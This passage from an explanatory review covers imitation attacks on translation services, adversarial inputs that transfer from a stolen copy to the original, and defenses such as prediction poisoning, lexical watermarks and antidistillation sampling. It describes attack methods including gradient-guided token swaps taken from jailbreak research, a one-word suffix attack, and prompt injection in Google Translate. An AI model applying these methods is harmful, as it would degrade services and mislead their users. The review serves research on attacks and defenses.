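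Each of the eight sets of attacks succeeded on the system used to choose it. Only 2 of the 56 transfers to other systems succeeded when the attacker had no human translations, compared with 16 when the attacker had them. Every set of altered sentences made every system's translations worse, but usually by less than the sentences had changed. Choosing paraphrases that worked against seven systems at once was more effective. Without human translations, these attacks succeeded on the eighth system in four of eight cases.

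These results are compatible with the Berkeley rates because the two studies counted different things. Wallace and colleagues counted individual sentences and left out those that had failed on the copy, while Merkhofer and colleagues judged each set of 1,418 sentences as a whole. The latter's figures for single sentences look better for the attacker, with 35 percent of the transferred sentences having $S$ above 1 even without human translations.

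The criterion also suits some attacks better than others. Malicious nonsense would always fail it, because that attack is meant to ruin the input and preserve the translation. A flip from "sad" to "happy" changes only a few characters of the output, so it would count for little even if it misled every reader.

The MITRE attacks also went from one independently built system to another, so they resemble the Berkeley control (8.8 percent) more than an attack from a purpose-built copy. They are good evidence that an attacker cannot pick just any available translation model and expect attacks developed on it to work against another system, but they do not test how much a copy would help.

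### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Commercial translators were still vulnerable to altered inputs in experiments published in September 2025. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) attacked Google Translate, Alibaba's translator and Baidu's using a substitute model much cruder than a copy. Their method queries the target translator with 50 texts, sorts the texts and outputs into three groups by meaning, and trains a small classifier to predict the group. It then replaces words with synonyms that push a text toward the group furthest from its meaning.

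With one attempt per text, the transferred inputs cut BLEU for English to French by 23 percent on Google, 41 percent on Alibaba and 40 percent on Baidu. For English to Chinese, the cuts were 41, 57 and 57 percent. An older method that repeatedly queried the service cut Baidu's English to Chinese BLEU by 68 percent, but it needed about 46 queries per text and changed the English more.

These figures probably overstate the harm, because BLEU can also fall when a service translates a synonym correctly. But if the attack does cause real errors, an attacker may not need a close copy of the service, or even a model that can translate.

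*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) uses the nearest successor to the Berkeley search, for language models, to build harder tests for translators. Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues adapted the method from work on chat models that used gradient-guided token swaps to find text that defeats safety training. Their gradients come from a model that predicts how badly a text will translate from the source alone.

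They altered 200 English texts and had three models translate them into five languages. The average score on xCOMET, an automatic quality measure from 0 to 1, fell from 0.93 to 0.82. The drop was 0.11 for Google's Gemini-3-Flash, 0.09 for its open model TranslateGemma and 0.13 for NLLB, an older multilingual system. Gradient-guided changes can therefore also work on a current language model that the search never queried.

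But the search could change the meaning of the text. It turned a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report into one about an odd old man insulting Marta at the market. Human raters also found the altered texts less grammatical, scoring them 2.4 out of 5 against 4.0 for the originals. Gradients were not essential, since asking a language model to replace two words in each text lowered the average to 0.86. Kalikman and colleagues show that such searches can find text that is hard to translate, which is a weaker result than making a model mistranslate a sentence of the attacker's choice.

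Newer models cope far better with accidental errors. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, swapped adjacent letters in English sentences and measured the German translations with COMET, a related quality score. They estimated that if every word contained a swap, an older model built for that one language pair would lose 74 points, NLLB would lose 22 and GPT-3.5 only 4. All three had scored between 84 and 89 on clean text. But resistance to random typos does not guarantee resistance to deliberately chosen words, since the same version of NLLB had the largest drop in the tests by Kalikman and colleagues.

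The suffix dropper also has a successor in *NMT-Obfuscator Attack* (2024), which describes a way to make a translation model ignore a whole sentence by adding one word. It targeted Marian and mBART50, two open models whose gradients anyone can compute.

Google Translate has changed since the Berkeley tests. Yao (2025), in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, announced that the service would use Gemini for text, starting in the United States and India, with German among the first languages. *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the new version sometimes answers a question in the text instead of translating it. Exploiting that weakness, however, requires neither gradients nor a copy. The 2020 inputs were fitted to an older system, and none of these later studies trained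 a copy of a current commercial translator to measure the transfer rate again.

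## Defenses tested in the paper and developed since

A translation service has to answer its customers and usually can't tell which of them is training a copy, but it can choose which translations to return. Wallace and colleagues tested a defense called prediction poisoning, in which the service returns slightly altered translations that mislead the training of a copy. Serving worse translations to everyone would also make copies worse, but it would hurt the service just as much, so the defense aimed to reduce the copy's quality more than the service's.

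### How prediction poisoning works

Tribhuvanesh Orekondy and colleagues had introduced prediction poisoning for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. The calculation it requires is impractical for translation, where a model picks each token from a vocabulary of 5,000 to 50,000. Wallace, Stern and Song replaced it with a search among finished translations.

Training changes a model's weights in small steps, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights sets the direction of each step. (The attacks used gradients with respect to the input instead.) An altered translation with a different gradient sends the copy's training in a different direction. For each sentence, the service does the following:

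1. It translates the sentence as usual and generates 100 alternatives. Forty come from two versions of beam search, which looks for highly probable translations, and 60 from three kinds of random sampling.
2. It computes the BLEU score of each alternative against its own original translation and discards those below a threshold of 70, 80 or 90, the "BLEU match" threshold.
3. It computes the gradient that each remaining alternative would produce in a model being trained. The defender can't see the attacker's model, so ten versions of a Transformer, saved at ten points in its training, stand in for it.
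4. It returns the alternative whose gradient points furthest from the original's.

If $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient for the original translation and $\tilde{\mathbf{g}}$ the gradient for an alternative, the angle between them is

$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{\mathbf{g}\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{g}}}{\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert\,\lVert\tilde{\mathbf{g}}\rVert}\right)$$

Suppose the gradients were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, so the angle between them is about 53 degrees. A training step along the second vector makes only 60 percent of the intended progress and also moves the weights sideways. At 90 degrees, the step would make no progress.

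The service keeps its original translation if no alternative passes the threshold, or if the largest angle is no greater than the average on a separate set of sentences.

In the paper's example, the victim translates a German sentence as "other places in the country had similar rooms". One alternative replaces "places" with "sites", which is harmless. Another begins with "another place", which changes the plural to a singular. The BLEU filter can accept either, so some customers would receive the error.

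### Results

For this test, Wallace and colleagues reused the simulation in which the copy had the same architecture, settings and German sentences as its victim. At one setting of the defense, the victim's BLEU fell by 0.8 points, from 34.6 to 33.8, and the copy's fell by 1.8, from 34.5 to 32.7. The victim's lead therefore grew from 0.1 points to 1.1, which Wallace and colleagues describe as a small competitive advantage.

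Wallace, Stern and Song also measured how closely the copy still resembled the victim and how often malicious nonsense inputs developed using the copy also worked on the victim.

| BLEU match threshold | Inter-system BLEU | Transfer rate | Original translation returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 69.7 | 38.0% | always |
| 90 | 63.9 | 32.5% | 72.8% |
| 80 | 57.8 | 29.5% | 62.3% |
| 70 | 53.5 | 27.0% | 71.1% |

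At thresholds of 80 and 70, the score fell below the 62.1 measured between two independently trained Transformers, so copying no longer made the model more similar to the original.

Wallace, Stern and Song say the defense prevents about 20 to 40 percent of the additional errors that an attacker gains from having a copy. To estimate how many attacks would transfer without one, they trained two Transformers on separate halves of the data and found a transfer rate of 11.5 percent. The copy therefore added 38 − 11.5 = 26.5 percentage points, and the defense removed between 5.5 and 11 of them:

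$$\frac{38-32.5}{26.5}\approx 21\% \qquad\qquad \frac{38-27}{26.5}\approx 42\%$$

Wallace, Stern and Song call the baseline very rough, and their claimed reductions depend on it. Measured against the full 38 percent, the reductions are 14 and 29 percent. Even at the strongest setting, attacks transferred more than twice as often as they did between the two separately trained models.

### Limits of the test

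The service returned its original translation between 62 and 73 percent of the time, so the copy learned mostly from unaltered data. The service kept its original more often at a threshold of 70 than at 80, although it should have done so less often, since a threshold of 70 admits every alternative that 80 admits. The minimum angle may have been higher in the run at 70, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

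The ten stand-in models and the copy were all Transformers. Wallace and colleagues didn't test the defense against the mismatched copies from their earlier simulations, and gradients that mislead one kind of model may have less effect on another. Their attacker also trained on whatever translations it received, without adapting to the defense.

The defense also requires more computation. Producing 100 translations and their gradients in parallel saves time, but the service would still have to do all that work for every customer. The victim in the test was a small local model, so the results don't show how much computation the defense would require in a commercial service or how well it would protect one.

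### Simpler measures

The paper also reviews simpler defenses and finds a weakness in each. Its \$10 estimate for copying a service assumes unlimited free queries. Rate limits would end those, but an attacker could still collect the data slowly or pay for it. Adding noise to a model's probabilities also slows an attacker without stopping them.

Query detection looks for customers who send long runs of unusual text. Legitimate customers do this too, so a service might block them by mistake.

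Watermarks of the time required a service to deliberately answer a few chosen inputs wrongly and later check whether a suspected copy made the same errors. Wallace, Stern and Song object that a thief can remove such a watermark by training the copy further.

Wallace, Stern and Song suggest defending against adversarial inputs by training on them or by using a language model to spot ungrammatical text. The language model might catch malicious nonsense but could miss a targeted flip, which can leave a sentence looking normal.

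### Watermarks in word choice

Some later research tried to prove copying after the fact. In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark*, He, Xu and colleagues (2021) cite the Berkeley study as evidence that imitation attacks work on commercial services. They argue that preventing such attacks is hard without making the service worse for legitimate users. They also reject watermarks based on deliberate mistakes, because the owner would have to store the wrong answers given to every user and then pay to test a suspected copy on them.

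Their watermark biases all the service's output toward certain words. The owner keeps a secret list of words that have interchangeable versions. A hash function, which turns text into an arbitrary-looking number, determines which version of each word the service always uses. In the spelling variant, the service might use the British "colour" but the American "center". In the synonym variant, it replaces some common adjectives with rarer ones, such as "great" with "outstanding".

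To test a suspected copy, the owner sends it sentences and counts the listed words in its output. Suppose there are $n$ of them, and $k$ are the version that the secret rule prescribes. The hit rate is $k/n$. If every word has $M$ alternatives, a model that never saw the watermark should match with probability $p = 1/(M+1)$. A binomial test then gives the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed:

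$$P = 2\min\{\Pr(X\ge k),\ \Pr(X\le k)\}, \qquad \Pr(X\ge k)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\frac{n!}{j!\,(n-j)!}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

With two spellings per word, 15 matches out of 15 give $2\times(1/2)^{15}$, or about 0.00006.

He and colleagues tested copies of a German-to-English model on 200 sentences:

| Watermark | BLEU | Hit rate | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | about chance | above 0.1 |
| Spelling | 29.8 | 1.00 | below $10^{-4}$ |
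| Synonyms, one alternative | 30.2 | 0.87 | below $10^{-4}$ |
| Synonyms, two alternatives | 30.1 | 0.92 | below $10^{-8}$ |

The synonym watermark remained detectable when the attacker queried the victim with TED talks or legal texts. It was still detectable when only 10 percent of the copy's training translations came from the victim and the rest from humans.

The test treats every listed word as an independent coin toss, which is doubtful. A system that always uses American spelling makes the same choice each time a word recurs, so a few frequent words could push the score far from chance even if the system isn't an imitation. The unwatermarked models scored near chance, but on a small sample of 200 sentences.

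Replacing words with synonyms can also damage the text. In a summarization test, one imitation model produced the phrase "a outstanding deal of individual variability". Xuanli He and colleagues consider visible word choices an advantage in court because a judge can understand them, but an attacker can see them too.

### Making the watermark harder to find

A year later, *CATER* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2022) showed that word frequencies expose the earlier scheme. If a service always writes "outstanding" for "great", "great" becomes much rarer than in ordinary text and "outstanding" much more common. Among the 100 most frequent words the paper examined, the watermarked ones changed most in frequency.

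*CATER* makes the choice depend on grammar. The service might use "area" after a pronoun and "region" after an article. If the two contexts are equally common and writers normally use both words equally in each, the overall frequencies stay the same, although the choice within each context is now completely predictable. To choose the rules, He and colleagues minimize

$$D\big(\hat P(w),\,P(w)\big)\;-\;\frac{\alpha}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C} D\big(\hat P(w\mid c),\,P(w\mid c)\big)$$

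where $P$ and $\hat P$ are word frequencies before and after watermarking, $C$ is the set of grammatical contexts, and $D$ measures the difference between two distributions. The first term keeps overall frequencies close to normal. The second rewards large changes within each context, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

More detailed contexts hide the rules better. With 36 parts of speech, a rule based on one neighboring word has 36 possible contexts, and a rule based on three has 36³, or 46,656. With so many contexts, an attacker who knows the method would find many where one synonym dominates by chance, and couldn't easily tell these from the real rules.

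This secrecy weakens the evidence. In translation, *CATER* lowered BLEU from 31.1 to 30.8 and gave a $P$ below $10^{-7}$, compared with $10^{-13}$ for the older spelling scheme in the same tests. More detailed contexts weakened the evidence further. *CATER* also needed more than half of the copy's training data to come from the victim, while the older scheme needed a tenth.

He and colleagues warn that a company could misuse the method to sue innocent competitors, and suggest that judges require a $P$ below $10^{-6}$. Several of their results may not meet that standard. For example, when the victim was a version of mBART, they reported only that $P$ was below $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ for the translation copies. They also note that the watermark is useless if the thief never releases the copy, because the owner has nothing to test.

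*CATER* credits Wallace and colleagues, along with Xu and colleagues, with extending imitation attacks from classifiers to text generation. Like the 2021 paper, it addresses the threat described in the Berkeley study but does not develop that study's defense.

### Watermarks for language models

Language models can follow instructions, so *ModelShield* (Pang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) asks the model to include watermark words of its own choosing in its answers. The owner records these words for each query. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the same queries and computes the share of each answer made up of the recorded words. A 50-token answer that includes six tokens of recorded words scores 0.12. The owner then checks whether the highest-scoring answers exceed 0.11, a threshold set just above the scores of human text.

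Pang and colleagues used ChatGPT to watermark 4,000 answers in each of two datasets, then trained copies from three public models on those answers. The copies scored clearly higher than models trained on ordinary ChatGPT answers. The watermark words made up only about 2 percent of a typical answer.

Very short answers leave little room for a watermark. When answers had at most five tokens, GPT-4o inserted one only 24 percent of the time. Translations may be hard to watermark for a similar reason, because the source sentence limits which words a translator can add.

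ModelShield also requires the owner to know which queries the suspect made. This is easier to determine with one customer account than with the thousands of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in 2026.

### Defenses against distillation since 2025

Models that write out their reasoning give attackers much richer training data, and researchers are again looking for ways to make that data less useful to them. In 2025, Yash Savani and colleagues introduced antidistillation sampling, which closely resembles prediction poisoning. It also uses a stand-in for the attacker's model, but it steers each token as the model writes instead of choosing among finished texts, as prediction poisoning does.

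Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, derive this type of defense from a general rule:

$$p_{\text{released}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ p_{\text{original}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}$$

Here $v$ is how much the answer $y$ would help a copy learn, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the defense. Suppose two answers are equally likely, one with $v = 1$ and the other with $v = 0$. With $\lambda = 1$, the probability of the first falls from 50 to 27 percent. But answers that help a copy learn are often good answers for customers too.

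Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, report that antidistillation sampling cuts a copy's accuracy on school mathematics problems by about 40 percent when the original model loses 20 percent. The Berkeley defense lowered the copy's BLEU by about 5 percent and the original's by about 2 percent. The measures differ, but in both cases the copy lost roughly twice as much as the original. Few companies would accept a 20 percent loss. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) also reports that some of the altered reasoning switched languages or became incoherent, even when the final answer was right.

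These figures also assume a passive attacker, as the 2020 test did. Libon and colleagues found that modest changes in the attacker's assumed resources and access restored most of the copy's accuracy. Allouah and colleagues found that when attackers adapted their training to the defense, their copies were about 50 percent more accurate than those of passive attackers. Their own defense increased the original model's running time 1.6 times, versus 2.9 times for the leading method, but they conclude that strong distillation is still hard to stop.

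Further training can also undo the damage. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested antidistillation sampling at strengths that reduced the original model's performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent. After reinforcement learning, copies trained on data from the two weaker settings performed almost as well as a copy trained on unaltered data. The copies had only half a billion parameters and the tests covered only mathematics, so the result may not hold for larger models or other tasks.

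Other proposals rewrite answers after the model produces them. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), Ma, Yeoh and colleagues report that rewriting the reasoning made it much less useful for training, kept or improved the original model's performance, and could add a watermark with almost no false alarms. But Allouah and colleagues found that this approach can seriously reduce the quality of the reasoning. *DistillGuard* (2026) tests paraphrasing at three strengths and, according to Libon and colleagues, acknowledges that stronger attackers could make such defenses less effective. In November, *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposed varying the style of the answers, which avoids a computationally intensive search for misleading outputs.

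Companies already alter some outputs. Libon and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic return summaries instead of full reasoning, and that leaked source code for Anthropic's programming tool contained a measure that inserts fake tool descriptions. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that changing individual answers can work, because a researcher and an attacker may ask for the same proof. They recommend looking for suspicious patterns across many queries, but this again raises the problem of query detection that Wallace and colleagues described in 2020. A company would first have to work out which accounts belong to the same attacker.

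OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes stopping an operation that had been extracting hidden reasoning since early July. In October, Anthropic said that early evidence showed its new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. A copied model's abilities need not fall by the same proportion.
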